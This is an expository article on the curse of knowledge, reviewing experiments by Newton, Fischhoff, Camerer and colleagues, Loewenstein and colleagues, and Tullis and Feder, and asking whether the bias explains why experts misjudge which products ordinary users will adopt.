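# The curse of knowledge and why experts misjudge what ordinary users will adopt

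## What the curse of knowledge is and what it is meant to explain

The curse of knowledge is the failure to set aside one's own knowledge when judging what less informed people know, think or will do. Psychologists and economists study it as a bias in judgment. Business writers also cite it as a reason engineers, marketers and, more recently, AI researchers misjudge which products the public will adopt.

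The best-known illustration comes from Elizabeth Newton's Stanford University doctoral dissertation, *The rocky road from actions to intentions* (1990). Newton assigned each participant to be a "tapper" or a "listener". Tappers picked a well-known song, such as "Happy Birthday", and tapped out its rhythm on a table, and listeners tried to name the song. Before the listeners guessed, Newton asked the tappers how likely a correct answer was, and they put the chance at 50%. *The Curse of Knowledge* (Heath and Heath, 2006), a Harvard Business Review article, reports that listeners named 3 of the 120 songs, or 2.5%.

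Three correct answers out of 120 is 2.5%, which some retellings, such as Business Pundit's *The Curse of Knowledge*, round up to 3%. The 120 seems to count performances rather than different songs, since the blog post *Music Monday Can You Name That Tune Most Likely Not* (2019) lists only 25 songs for the experiment. With so few correct answers, the true success rate could easily be 1% or 6%, but it could not plausibly be near 50%.

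The usual explanation is that tappers cannot help hearing the melody in their heads, while listeners hear only a string of knocks, so tappers overestimate how much of the song the knocks convey. The task is extreme, though, because a tapped rhythm carries very little of a song and the listener has no other clues. Someone learning to use a new phone can read the labels, press a different button or ask a friend.

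### Where the term came from

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber introduced the term "curse of knowledge" in print in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989), shortly before Newton's dissertation, and credited Robin Hogarth, a researcher on decision making, with suggesting it. Many economic models describe markets in which one side knows more than the other, as the seller of a used car knows more than the buyer. These models assumed that the better-informed side could work out what the other side would think. Camerer and colleagues argued that people do this badly because they cannot ignore the extra information they hold. In their experiment, trading in a market cut the bias by about half.

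Their definition also gives the error a direction, because a cursed guess about other people falls between what those people really think and what the guesser knows. For example, someone selling a car with a hidden fault may lower the price as if buyers could see the fault, and so lose money by knowing about it. Camerer and colleagues pointed out that this can make the market work better, since the price then reflects the fault.

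The idea of the curse of knowledge built on psychological evidence of hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overstate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the central experiments in 1975, in a paper that a medical journal later reprinted (Fischhoff, 2003, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*).

In the first experiment, students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. One group read no ending. Each of four other groups read a last sentence that presented a different outcome as true, so three of those groups read a false ending. Everyone then estimated each outcome's probability in light of the passage. Students who read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, and those who read that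 the British had won put it at 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across different events and endings. In every one, students who had read that an outcome occurred rated it as more probable than students who had read no ending, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

Another experiment comes closer to the curse of knowledge because it asked about other people. Fischhoff gave the same passages to 94 students and asked them to guess how students elsewhere, who did not know the ending, had answered. Students who had read no ending guessed that the others gave a British victory a 26.4% chance. Those who had read that the British won guessed 39.4%, even though they were reminded on the page that the other students had not known what happened. Knowing an ending raised the guess for 14 of the 16 endings, by 8.7 points on average. The increase was not much smaller than the 10.8 points in the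 first experiment, where students were not asked to ignore anything.

People have the same trouble recalling their own past opinions. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various events on the trips were. Weeks or months later, the students tried to recall their answers. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and underestimated those they had given to the rest.

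FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a public record of repeated experiments, lists three attempts to replicate Fischhoff's 1975 paper, one successful and two failed. Chen and colleagues (2021), with 890 participants, reproduced an experiment in which people try to answer as if they had never learned the outcome. Seda and colleagues (2025) did not find the effect and concluded that the original has low replicability. Other researchers have found hindsight bias in many different tasks over fifty years, so the evidence for it does not depend on this one paper, but the exact effect sizes Fischhoff measured are less certain.

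Experiments also suggest that people do not anticipate the problem. In Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006), *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, participants had to predict how uninformed people would perform. They valued extra information even when having it lowered their earnings.

### Experts, ordinary users and adoption

Most of the people in these experiments were students who knew one thing that others did not, either the name of a song or how a war ended, whereas the claim about products concerns experts. An expert here is someone who knows much more about a product or technology than its intended users do, such as its designer, its seller or a researcher in the field. The term is relative to the product, so a heart surgeon is an expert on surgical instruments but very likely not on accounting software. An ordinary user is an intended user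 with no special training or interest in the technology.

Experts and ordinary users differ in knowledge by much more than the single fact that separated Fischhoff's groups. An expert has spent years acquiring vocabulary, habits and a sense of what can go wrong, so there is no one fact to try to disregard. That might make the curse stronger in experts. But many experts have watched beginners struggle, which the students in the laboratory had no chance to do. Experiments that add a single fact cannot show which of these differences matters more.

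Adoption means taking up a product and continuing to use it. Hearing about a product, buying it or trying it once does not count. Someone who downloads a budgeting app, opens it once and never returns has not adopted it, but a company that counts downloads will record a success. Forecasts of "use" can easily go wrong because the forecaster and the person who checks the forecast may have different measures in mind.

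People also adopt at different times. The sociologist Everett Rogers popularized a division of adopters into five groups in the book *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). Rogers assumed that adoption dates follow a bell curve and cut the curve at fixed distances from the average date:

- innovators, the first 2.5% to adopt
- early adopters, the next 13.5%
- the early majority, 34%
- the late majority, another 34%
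- laggards, the last 16%

The descriptions of these groups go back to research on American farmers in the 1950s, in which innovators had larger farms, more education and more money than their neighbors, and were more willing to take risks. The percentages are shares of the people who eventually adopt. The curve excludes people who never adopt, so a forecaster cannot use it to predict whether a new product will reach a majority of the public.

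An expert is most likely to hear from the early groups in Rogers's scheme, because early adopters are often the customers who give a company detailed comments on its product. A designer who listens carefully to them may misjudge the late majority even without the curse of knowledge.

### From knowledge to a wrong forecast in three links

Heath and Heath applied Newton's result to business. They wrote that marketers and customers, like tappers and listeners, suffer from a large imbalance of information. They were concerned with communication and advised using concrete language and stories. Business Pundit goes much further, stating that the curse "can cause all your good intentioned new products to fail". Neither source tests the curse's effect on products.

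Bad communication and bad forecasting are separate failures. The blog Conversable Economist repeats a story by the psychologist Steven Pinker about an eminent biologist who gave a jargon-filled talk to a general audience at a technology conference. Nobody could follow it, and when the host asked for a clearer account, the biologist seemed surprised and rather annoyed. The story shows an expert misjudging what an audience knows, but it involves no prediction about what the audience would later buy or use.

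To get from the curse of knowledge to a wrong adoption forecast, an argument needs three links:

1. The expert's knowledge distorts the expert's picture of what ordinary users know.
2. The distorted picture leads the expert to misjudge how hard the product is for those users and how much it is worth to them.
3. The misjudgment of difficulty and value carries through into the forecast of how many people will adopt the product.

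Overestimating what users know does not always lead an expert to misjudge adoption. Suppose the designer of a budgeting app believes that 80% of the public knows what it means to "reconcile" an account, and the true figure is 30%. If the app reconciles accounts automatically and never shows the word, the mistake doesn't make the app harder to use. If the word is on every screen, users may be confused for a minute and then learn it, or they may give up. Even a confusing app can spread because an employer requires it or because the alternatives are worse. The company may also forecast adoption from the sales of an earlier version rather than from the designer's beliefs about users.

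Newton's and Fischhoff's experiments concern how experts judge what other people know. They do not show that experts misjudge adoption, because no one in them had a product to choose, and an 8.7-point rise in a guess about other students' opinions cannot be converted into a number of lost customers. Evidence that knowledge distorts forecasts of adoption has to come from studies in which one person forecast adoption and another later counted it.

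The curse of knowledge is also hard to test as an explanation because it can account for errors in either direction. An expert who finds a product easy may assume that everyone will and forecast too much adoption, while one who knows the product's faults may assume that the public sees them too, as the car seller does, and forecast too little. After a forecast has failed, it is usually possible to find some piece of expert knowledge that would have produced the error. Hindsight bias makes this worse, because someone who already knows that a product flopped sees its confusing menu as an obvious cause but would overlook the same menu in a successful product. A fair test would require specifying in advance what the expert knows that users do not, and whether that knowledge should raise or lower the forecast.

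### Projection, overconfidence and self-interest

Experts can misjudge the public for other reasons, and three of these are easy to confuse with the curse of knowledge.

Projection means using one's own tastes or opinions to judge other people's. An engineer who enjoys adjusting settings may assume that customers will too, even when the customers know everything the engineer knows. Projection can also combine with the curse of knowledge. Fischhoff found that students who guessed the answers of similar students gave roughly the answers they would have given themselves. This method is sensible when both groups have the same information, but it goes wrong when only the guesser knows the outcome.

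*The Trouble With Overconfidence*, by Moore and Healy, distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence: overestimating one's own performance, ranking oneself too high against others, and being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. All three concern how people judge their own performance or beliefs, whereas the curse of knowledge concerns how they judge people who know less. A designer may be modest about the product, attach a wide margin of error to the forecast, and still assume that users understand the menus. In practice, overconfidence and the curse can be hard to separate. Moore and Healy found that people overestimate their own performance on difficult tasks, and tapping a song so that a stranger can name it is very difficult. Some of the tappers' error may therefore have come from overestimating how well they tapped, and the gap between the predicted 50% and the actual 2.5% cannot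 rule that out.

Self-interest can inflate a forecast without any error of judgment. A founder who needs investors has a reason to announce a high number and may privately expect much less. Camerer and colleagues paid participants for accurate guesses about what less informed people had predicted, so exaggerating would only have lost them money, but the bias remained. Public forecasts about products seldom carry a similar reward for accuracy. A company's launch announcement may reflect what its staff believe about users, what they want buyers and investors to believe, or a mixture that an outsider cannot separate.

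## Measuring how far private knowledge distorts a forecast of others

Fischhoff used percentage points to measure the effect of knowing an outcome. That works for guesses about probabilities, but the results can't be compared with the bias in guesses about a share price or the time a beginner needs to learn a product. Camerer and colleagues expressed the error as a share of the gap between what less informed people think and what the better informed person knows. This share, the bias index w, normally runs from 0 (no bias) to 1 (full bias).

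### The formula

Let X be the quantity that people are forecasting, such as a company's profit per share. The public has a set of information I0, and E(X|I0) is the best forecast of X from that information. An expert has a larger set, I1, which contains everything in I0. The expert has to forecast the public's forecast, or E[E(X|I0)|I1].

A rule of probability theory, the law of iterated expectations, gives the right answer:

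E[E(X|I0)|I1] = E(X|I0)

The expert's extra information drops out. Since the expert has everything the public has, the expert can work out the public's forecast from I0 alone. Knowing the true profit doesn't help, because the public didn't know it. Camerer and colleagues modeled the curse of knowledge as a departure from this rule, in which the expert's guess is a weighted average of the informed and uninformed forecasts:

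E[E(X|I0)|I1] = wE(X|I1) + (1 − w)E(X|I0)

Solving for w gives the bias index:

w = (expert's guess of the public's forecast − public's forecast) / (expert's own forecast − public's forecast)

Suppose the public predicts a profit of 2.00 and the true figure is 3.00. An expert who knows this figure expects the public to say 2.60. The guess is 0.60 too high, and the gap between the true figure and the public's prediction is 1.00, so w = 0.6. If the true profit were 1.00 instead, an expert with the same w would expect the public to say 1.40, which is too low. The direction of the error therefore depends on whether the private information is better or worse than the public believes, not on the size of w.

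The index becomes unreliable when the public's forecast is close to the truth, because the gap in the denominator is then tiny and a small error produces a very large w.

Economists still use the formula. *Information Projection* (Madarász, 2012) presents a more general model of the same tendency to exaggerate how far others share one's information. Information projection is another name for the curse of knowledge and is distinct from projecting one's tastes. *Information Provision and the Curse of Knowledge* (Banerjee, Davis and Gondhi, 2026) treats w as a probability, so an expert with w = 0.6 acts as if there were a 60% chance that the other person had also seen the private information.

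### The 1989 experiment

To calculate w, the experimenters needed to know what an uninformed public thought. They asked 51 students at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, to predict the 1980 earnings per share of eight real but little-known companies. For each company, the students read its earnings through 1979 and a report from Value Line, an investment research publisher. Students earned $1 for each prediction within 10% of the actual figure.

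Two months later, two groups of nine other Wharton students received the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in. They traded assets that paid a dividend equal to the earlier group's mean prediction. The actual earnings did not affect the dividend, so a trader who wanted to make money had to ignore them.

The procedure for each company was as follows:

1. The traders read the report and estimated the first group's mean prediction.
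2. Each trader received two assets and $50 in cash, which the trader later had to repay, and the group traded by calling out bids and offers.
3. The traders estimated the mean prediction again, received new assets and cash, and traded a second time.
4. They made a third estimate. The experimenters then announced the first group's mean prediction and paid the dividends.

Each estimate within 10% of the mean earned another 25 cents. Traders could also sell assets they did not own if they paid the dividend themselves, so anyone who thought a price was too high could profit from selling.

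One of the reports shows how knowing the answer could mislead a trader. Diamond Shamrock, an energy and chemicals company, earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The Value Line report mentioned that an acquisition had cut the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and would matter less in 1980. To someone who knows the 1980 result, this remark seems enough to predict it, since $3.37 plus 30 cents is $3.67. But the report also warned that chemical sales would soon fall, and a reader who did not know the result had no reason to give the remark about the acquisition more weight than that warning.

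Prices settled between the first group's mean prediction and the actual earnings, and Camerer and colleagues could reject both w = 0 and w = 1. Price bias was smaller in the second trading period than in the first in 11 of the 13 cases where they could compare the two, though the reduction was statistically significant in only four. The traders' own estimates improved less consistently. Of the 131 revisions that clearly changed the bias, 83 reduced it and 48 increased it.

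To separate the effect of the market from the effects of money and practice, the experimenters gave the same guessing task to MBA students at the University of Chicago, who worked alone and knew the actual earnings. Each earned $1 for every guess within 10% of the first group's mean. Nineteen received only this payment, and 13 also learned the correct answer after each guess. The students with feedback did better on some companies and worse on others, with no overall gain.

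A group of 13 is too small to rule out a modest benefit from feedback. The lesson from one company was also hard to apply to the next, because actual earnings were sometimes above the first group's prediction and sometimes below it. The experiment had no unpaid group, so it can't show how large the bias would have been without payment.

Another 31 Chicago students guessed the first group's mean without knowing the actual earnings. Their guesses scattered evenly around that mean, so the informed students' error did not come from a general difficulty in predicting what Wharton students would say.

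The traders' final estimates were about half as biased as those of the informed students who worked alone. In the invented example above, halving w from 0.6 to 0.3 would lower the expert's guess from 2.60 to 2.30, still well above the public's 2.00. The reduction was statistically significant for three of the eight companies, and for two companies the traders were slightly more biased than the students who worked alone. The traders had also made two earlier estimates for each company, so some of their advantage may have come from thinking about the question three times.

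### Why trading reduced the bias

Camerer and colleagues suggested that less biased traders act more often, and that the rest learn from their bids and offers. This requires the less biased traders to know that they are less biased, because if everyone felt equally sure, the most biased would trade just as much.

After the experiment, the traders predicted how they ranked within their group. For trading profits, the correlation between predicted and actual rank was 0.99 in one group and 0.60 in the other. For earnings from estimates, it was 0.58 and 0.78, respectively. These figures probably overstate how well traders could judge their own rank while trading, because they made the predictions after seeing the results for all eight companies.

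The evidence that less biased traders were more active is weaker. The experimenters ranked the nine traders in each market from −4 for the most biased first estimate to +4 for the least biased. The average rank of the person making a bid, offer or acceptance was 0.30; it would have been 0 if bias had made no difference to activity. The less biased half made 55.8% of these moves, excluding those by the middle-ranked trader, against an expected 50%. The difference was statistically significant, but the test treated every move as independent evidence even though only 18 people made all of them. Good estimates were also a poor predictor of trading success. The correlation between earnings from estimates and trading profits was 0.39 in one group and −0.03 in the other. Camerer and colleagues called the difference in activity small, and it seems too small to explain a halving of the bias by itself.

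Markets can also correct other errors of reasoning. In *The Effect of Monetary Feedback and Information Spillovers on Cognitive Errors*, Budescu and Maciejovsky (2004) used a logic puzzle in which people must choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. In their first study, 96 students tried the puzzle alone and then traded the cards in markets, where the correct cards paid money. Before trading, 17% solved it, and afterwards 70% did. Across four studies, they concluded that both payoffs and exposure to other people's trading helped. This supports the idea that traders learn from each other, but the puzzle had the same answer in every round, whereas each company in the 1989 experiment required a new estimate.

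Camerer (1992) reviewed a range of market experiments in *The Rationality of Prices and Volume in Experimental Markets* and concluded that markets often reduce individual errors but do not eliminate them, even under ideal conditions for learning. A product team that agrees on a sales forecast in a meeting lacks this partial correction, because nobody profits from betting against a colleague's number.

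### Selling to buyers who know less

The traders were much like underwriters, the banks that sell a company's new shares to investors. An underwriter has seen more of the company's records than investors have, but must set a price that suits what investors believe. Camerer and colleagues saw the same problem for clothing buyers at stores and for theater owners who see a film before the public does.

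Their model predicts that a cursed seller will charge too much for good products and too little for poor ones, relative to the profit-maximizing prices. Suppose two blenders look identical and shoppers would pay $60 for either, but one seller knows its blender is worth $100 and the other knows its blender is worth $30. With w = 0.5, the first seller expects shoppers to value the blender at $80 and the second expects $45. If they charge those prices, the first will be surprised by weak sales, while the second will sell easily but could have charged $15 more.

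The poor blender, like the used car with a hidden fault, illustrates the social benefit that Camerer and colleagues saw in the bias. The blender sells for $45 instead of $60, so its buyers lose less. The benefit of the good blender's $80 price is less clear, unless shoppers take the high price as a sign of quality. The experiment could not test whether they do, because its traders all had the same information and no uninformed shoppers took part.

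Banerjee and colleagues found that the effect of the curse depends on what the private knowledge is about. In their mathematical model, a founder wants money from an investor and can pay to produce a report on the project, such as the results of a clinical trial. In one version, the founder's private knowledge determines the project's return. A cursed founder thinks the investor may already know it and sees less reason to pay for a report, which leaves both of them worse off. In another version, the private knowledge does not affect the return but is needed to interpret the report. The cursed founder overestimates how much the investor will learn from the report and therefore produces reports more often.

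With a reporting cost of 0.2 in the model's units, raising w from 0 to 0.5 reduces the share of founders who produce a report from 40% to 30% in the first version of the model, but increases it from about 45% to 63% in the second. In the second version, the investor gains from the extra reports and the founder loses, while the firm's total value rises with a little bias but falls with a lot. The model assumes that the founder is unaware of the bias and that the investor is fully rational, so it shows what could happen rather than what real founders do.

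Less informed people may also anticipate the bias. Madarasz, Danz and Wang (2014), in *Biases of Others*, found that better informed people exaggerated how far others should act as if they had the same information. The less informed participants anticipated this when they chose how they would be paid. A later version of the work, *The Biases of Others* (Madarász, Danz and Wang, 2018), reported results that fit a model in which people expect the bias in others but underestimate it. If customers are similar, they may discount a seller's assurance that a product is simple.

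### Paying for information that harms a forecast

The traders in the 1989 study could not avoid seeing the actual earnings, but a company can choose whether to ask its chief engineer or a newcomer how customers will cope with a product. Loewenstein and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether people recognize that the less informed forecaster may be better.

The first involved 166 students. Fourteen tried to solve a puzzle that required an insight, and received $6 minus one cent for every second they took, up to ten minutes. Another 99 predicted how long a solver would take, and about half of them knew the solution. A predictor earned one cent for each second predicted, but nothing if the solver finished sooner. Loewenstein and colleagues designed these payments to put predictors in a position like that of a company that can improve an invention by waiting but loses out if a competitor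 launches first.

Only six of the 14 solvers succeeded, and the average time was 422 seconds, counting each failure as 600. Predictors who did not know the solution guessed 281 seconds on average, and those who knew it guessed 216. The informed predictors earned an average of $1.46, and the others earned $1.77. The payments gave everyone a reason to consider risk as well as accuracy, so the guesses are not pure estimates of solving time. But both groups faced the same payments, so the difference between their guesses still suggests the curse of knowledge.

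The remaining 53 students chose whether to receive the earnings of an informed or an uninformed predictor. They expected informed predictors to earn more ($3.43 against $2.77), and 33 of them (62%) chose an informed one. With so few students, this is only weak evidence that most people would choose the same way.

The second experiment tested whether people would pay for information that would harm their forecasts. Sixty-six business students watched three short clips that flickered between two nearly identical pictures, and they guessed what percentage of uninformed classmates would spot the difference. A guess within two percentage points of the truth earned $10, and one within five points earned $5. For one clip the students had no help, for another they read what the difference was, and for the remaining one they could give up a 50-cent bonus to open an envelope containing the answer.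 The order of the three conditions varied between students.

In fact, 20% of uninformed students spotted the difference.

| Condition | Mean guess | Mean earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Not told the difference | 30.1% | $1.21 |
| Told the difference | 58.2% | $0.45 |
| Left the envelope closed (47 students) | 34.6% | $1.49 |
| Opened the envelope (19 students) | 55.4% | $0 |

Knowing the answer raised the average guess by 28 points. Students who didn't know it still guessed about ten points too high, so the curse of knowledge does not account for the whole error. The 29% who opened the envelope gave up 50 cents and earned nothing from their guesses. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that some may have taken the price as a hint that the information was useful.

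Thirteen of the 66 students (20%) spotted the difference without being told. They guessed that 63.4% of their classmates would spot it too, while those who missed it guessed 21.9%. The successful students had found the answer through their own effort but still underestimated how hard it was. This weakens the idea that designers understand beginners because they were once beginners. But the successful students may have assumed that others were like them, which would be projection rather than the curse of knowledge.

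In the third experiment, 59 other students chose over six rounds whether to receive the earnings of an informed or an uninformed guesser from the second experiment. They chose an informed guesser, which cost 10 cents, 29% of the time. Those choices earned them 30 cents on average after the fee, compared with $1.17 from an uninformed guesser. From the third round on, the experimenters also revealed after each choice how many people had spotted the difference. The share choosing informed guessers fell from 34% in the fourth round to 19% in the sixth. Loewenstein and colleagues also describe a small earlier test in which Camerer auctioned the earnings figures from the 1989 experiment to 18 people. Most offered to pay at first, but very few did after four rounds. People can learn to avoid harmful information, at least when they quickly see how much money it loses them.

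The bias does not affect every kind of question. Loewenstein and colleagues noted that learning the answer to a trivia question often improves predictions of how many others will know it, because a surprising answer suggests that few people do. The solution to an insight puzzle, however, tends to look obvious once seen. By analogy, a phone designer may realize that the public doesn't know an obscure technical term, yet badly overestimate how many people will discover a hidden swipe gesture.

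### From company earnings to product adoption

Forecasting another group's earnings estimates is like forecasting demand for a product in that someone who knows more has to predict people who know less, and loses money by getting them wrong. The 1989 experiment is therefore good evidence for the first step in the argument, that private knowledge gives people a wrong picture of what others believe.

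This measure is a weaker guide to adoption, partly because the formula assumes that the expert knows everything the public knows. That was reasonable in the experiment, because the traders had read the same reports as the first group. The designer of a budgeting app knows the software better than its users do, but the users know more about their own bills, their habits and how much they trust an app with their bank account. The law of iterated expectations then no longer implies that the designer would forecast correctly by ignoring the extra knowledge. The designer may forecast badly out of ignorance of the users' lives, and calculating w would wrongly count that ignorance as part of the curse.

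Adoption is also a yes-or-no decision, so the size of w does not determine how many people's decisions an expert will predict wrongly. Suppose a beginner needs 60 minutes to learn the app, an expert needs 10, and the designer predicts that beginners will need 30. The designer's w is 0.6. If most beginners are willing to spend only 45 minutes, the designer will expect most of them to learn the app, but they will give up first. If most are willing to spend 90 minutes, the same w will not change the adoption forecast.

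## Why experts fail to set their knowledge aside

The bias index measures the size of the error but not its cause. A designer who underestimates how long beginners need to learn an app may have started from the time an expert needs and raised it too little, or may no longer be able to tell which parts of the app are hard. More careful thought should help in the first case but may do little in the second.

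Psychologists have proposed four main explanations: people start from their own view and adjust too little, they cannot suppress what they know, they assume a question is easy because the answer comes to mind easily, or they lose the clues that would show them what others find hard.

### Adjusting from one's own view

Nickerson argued in *The Projective Way of Knowing* that people use their own knowledge as a model of what others know. This shortcut is useful, but people often apply it uncritically and overestimate what others know.

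*Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (Epley, Keysar and colleagues, 2004) describes how people estimate someone else's view. They start from their own view and adjust it in small steps until the estimate seems plausible. Because a range of estimates usually seems plausible, they stop at the edge of that range nearest their own view.

In one experiment, 70 students heard phone messages, such as a man recommending a comedian to a friend. Some students had read that the man loved the show and others that he hated it, so they knew whether he was sincere or sarcastic, but the friend did not. On a scale from −1 (sincere) to 1 (sarcastic), students who judged what the speaker meant gave an average of 0.61 after bad events and −0.52 after good ones. Students who predicted the listener's interpretation gave 0.34 and −0.27, so they allowed only partly for the listener's ignorance.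 The listener would hear the same words either way, so the two predictions should have been the same. Instead, the gap between them was 54% of the gap between the two judgments of what the speaker meant, a bias index of about 0.54.

If adjustment takes effort, hurried people should be more biased. Epley and colleagues gave some students three seconds to answer and told others to take their time. The hurried students expected the friend to hear sarcasm in 66% of the messages that followed bad events and 28% of those that followed good ones. The unhurried students expected it in 50% and 45%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

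A prize for accuracy also reduced the bias in one experiment. Students tasted Coke and Pepsi from cups whose contents they knew, then guessed how many people could tell the drinks apart without that information. In an earlier test, half could. The students guessed 64.8% on average without a prize, and 54.4% when the most accurate guess could win a $50 gift certificate. But 50% is an obvious answer for a choice between two drinks, so the students offered the prize may have thought about the odds of guessing correctly rather than set their knowledge aside. In the 1989 market experiment, by contrast, the bias persisted even when participants were paid for accuracy.

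Another experiment used a chorus by the rock band Queen, played backwards. The experimenters told some students that people hear the phrase "It's fun to smoke marijuana" in it. Of these students, 88% then heard the phrase, while nobody heard it without the hint. Yet the students with the hint guessed that roughly half of their peers would hear it without one. Nodding makes people readier to accept an idea, and students who were nodding their heads guessed 55%, compared with 44% for those shaking them. That fits the theory, but the difference was not statistically significant on its own.

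The most direct evidence for stopping too early comes from comparing single estimates with ranges. One group estimated what percentage of readers would take an email as sincere, and another gave the lowest and highest percentages they found plausible. After bad events, the single estimates averaged 60.8%, near the bottom of the range of 59.3% to 73.2%. After good events, they averaged 78.1%, near the top of the range of 64.1% to 78.3%. Time pressure complicates this result, because hurried students estimated 44.3% after bad events, far below what other hurried students found plausible.

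### Suppressing knowledge and mistaking ease for simplicity

A closely related explanation is weak inhibition, meaning difficulty holding back a thought that comes automatically. If this is right, the bias should be strongest in people with the weakest inhibition. Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein (2016), in *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief*, reviewed a study of people aged 3 to 95 in which preschoolers and older adults were more biased than older children and younger adults. That pattern fits the explanation, but inhibition is probably not the whole cause. In another study they reviewed, young children with more hindsight bias were also worse at reasoning about other people's false beliefs, even after the researchers accounted for differences in inhibition.

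The bias also seems to work in only one direction. In an experiment with a puppet, children who had seen what was inside a toy overestimated how often the puppet would know, but children who had not seen inside did not overestimate the puppet's ignorance. If people assumed that others share their state of mind, both errors should have appeared. Similarly, in experiments by Loewenstein and colleagues, adults who missed the difference between flickering pictures judged their classmates' chances of spotting it almost correctly.

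The third explanation is fluency, the ease with which something comes to mind. The psychologists Colleen Kelley and Larry Jacoby argued in 1996 that people judge how hard a question is for others partly from their own experience of answering it. An accountant who instantly understands "accrual" may assume the word is easy, when years of practice have made it feel that way. In 2017, Birch and other researchers reported that people make this mistake even with facts they do not know, if the facts feel familiar.

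Ghrear and colleagues expect that several of these mechanisms work together and that their importance changes with age.

According to the fourth explanation, people infer what others know from cues such as whether they can answer a question themselves and how quickly. These cues are useful to a beginner, because a question that puzzles one beginner will probably puzzle others. Someone who has learned all the answers can answer every question quickly, so the cues no longer help them tell which questions others would find hard. *Predicting others' knowledge*, an earlier paper by the psychologist Jonathan Tullis, supported part of this idea. Its experiments suggested that people do not automatically base their estimates on their own knowledge, and that they weigh cues differently in different conditions.

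### What learning does to the cues

Tullis and Feder (2023), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, compared these explanations by following people as they learned. They measured calibration, which is how close the average estimate is to the true average, and resolution, which is how well the estimates separate items others find easy from those they find hard. If 20%, 50% and 80% of people know the answers to three questions, someone who guesses 50% for each has perfect calibration and no resolution. Someone who guesses 40%, 70% and 100% is 20 points too high on average but ranks the questions correctly.

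In Experiment 1, 131 students worked through the same 40 trivia questions three times. Each time, they typed an answer to each question, saw the correct answer, and estimated what percentage of other students would know it without studying. Their estimates could be compared with the results of a separate group of 100 students who had already answered the questions without help. The percentage of that group who knew the answer ranged from 2% to 89% across the questions and averaged 44%.

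| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' own correct answers | 43% | 81% | 88% |
| Time per answer | 10.6 s | 4.9 s | 4.2 s |
| Average overestimate of novices | 9 points | 11 points | 12 points |
| Resolution (correlation with true percentages) | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Both calibration and resolution worsened between the first and third rounds, with effect sizes (d, the difference in standard deviations) of 0.28 and 0.34. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The participants' own scores rose by 45 points while their overestimate of novices grew by only about three points, so they must have discounted most of what they had just learned.

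To find out why accuracy fell, Tullis and Feder used the lens model, a statistical method that separates how informative a cue is from how heavily people use it. Their cues were whether a participant answered correctly and how long the answer took. The method relates these cues first to the truth and then to the participant's estimates:

share of novices who know = a + b1 × (own answer correct) + b2 × (own time)

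participant's estimate = c + d1 × (own answer correct) + d2 × (own time)

A cue's validity is how strongly it is related to the actual outcome, and its utilization is how strongly it is related to the participant's judgment. If personal experience has higher utilization than validity, the participant is relying on it too much. A third measure, G, is how closely the participant's weighting of the cues matches the best possible weighting.

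In the linear model that Tullis and Feder fitted to the results, utilization fell from about 0.57 in the first round to 0.30 in the third, while validity fell from 0.48 to 0.29. Participants relied on their own experience too much at the start and about the right amount at the end. This counts against the explanation that people fail to suppress their knowledge, which predicts that utilization will exceed validity by more as they learn. It also counts against the fluency explanation, since participants gave less weight to their speed and success as answering became easier.

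G fell from 0.94 to 0.65. Tullis and Feder concluded that participants had relied less on their own experience but found nothing better to replace it, which made their estimates noisier. Part of the fall in G may be a statistical effect, because there is little variation from which to calculate the weights when people answer nearly everything correctly.

### Separating learning from repetition

Participants in Experiment 1 both learned the answers and saw the questions repeatedly, so either could have caused the decline. In Experiment 2, 131 students saw the correct answers to only half of the questions. Their scores rose from 40% to 88% on that half and stayed at about 37% on the other.

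In the fitted linear model, the overestimate for questions shown with answers was about 6 points after the first round and grew to about 10 after two more, so seeing an answer once harmed calibration more than the next two rounds combined. For questions shown without answers, the overestimate stayed within a point of zero.

The results for resolution are harder to explain by lost cues. Resolution fell by the same small amount (d = 0.19) whether or not participants saw the answers, even though the cues stayed just as informative for questions whose answers they never learned. Repetition alone may have made the estimates noisier. The evidence for a decline was also weak in both cases, and a Bayesian analysis slightly favored no change.

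Learning the answers also improved resolution, or how well people could rank the questions, probably because an obscure answer is itself a sign that few people know it. In the fitted model, resolution was about 0.50 in the third round for questions with answers, compared with 0.44 in the first round for questions without answers. Further practice reduced the advantage of knowing the answers, but people who knew them could still rank the questions better than people who did not.

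In Experiment 3, participants no longer had to answer a question before estimating. For half of the questions, the answer appeared on the screen. The 130 participants learned many of these answers, scoring 76% on those questions in a final test against 33% on the others, but neither calibration nor resolution changed significantly over the three rounds. They still gave higher estimates when they could see the answer. Tullis and Feder suggest that people pay less attention to their own ability when they do not have to demonstrate it first, though they warn that comparisons between experiments are less reliable.

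Experiment 4 made the comparison directly, with 352 participants who studied each answer between zero and three times. One group then answered each question just before estimating how many others would know it, while the other made all its estimates before answering any questions.

| | Answered first | Estimated first |
|---|---|---|
| Validity of own experience | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Utilization of own experience | 0.55 | 0.48 |
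| Resolution | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| G | 0.83 | 0.84 |

People who estimated first relied less on their own experience but were no better at telling hard questions from easy ones. Studying harmed their calibration slightly less. Tullis and Feder concluded that people have trouble telling hard questions from easy ones because they lack informative cues rather than because they rely too heavily on their own knowledge.

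The experiment is not a decisive test of that conclusion. Both groups still relied on their own experience much more than its validity justified. Estimating first removed only about a third of the excess, and a larger reduction might have improved resolution. Tullis and Feder also say they cannot determine from their results which mechanism damages calibration, so people may still adjust too little when they judge how much others know overall.

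### What effort can and cannot correct

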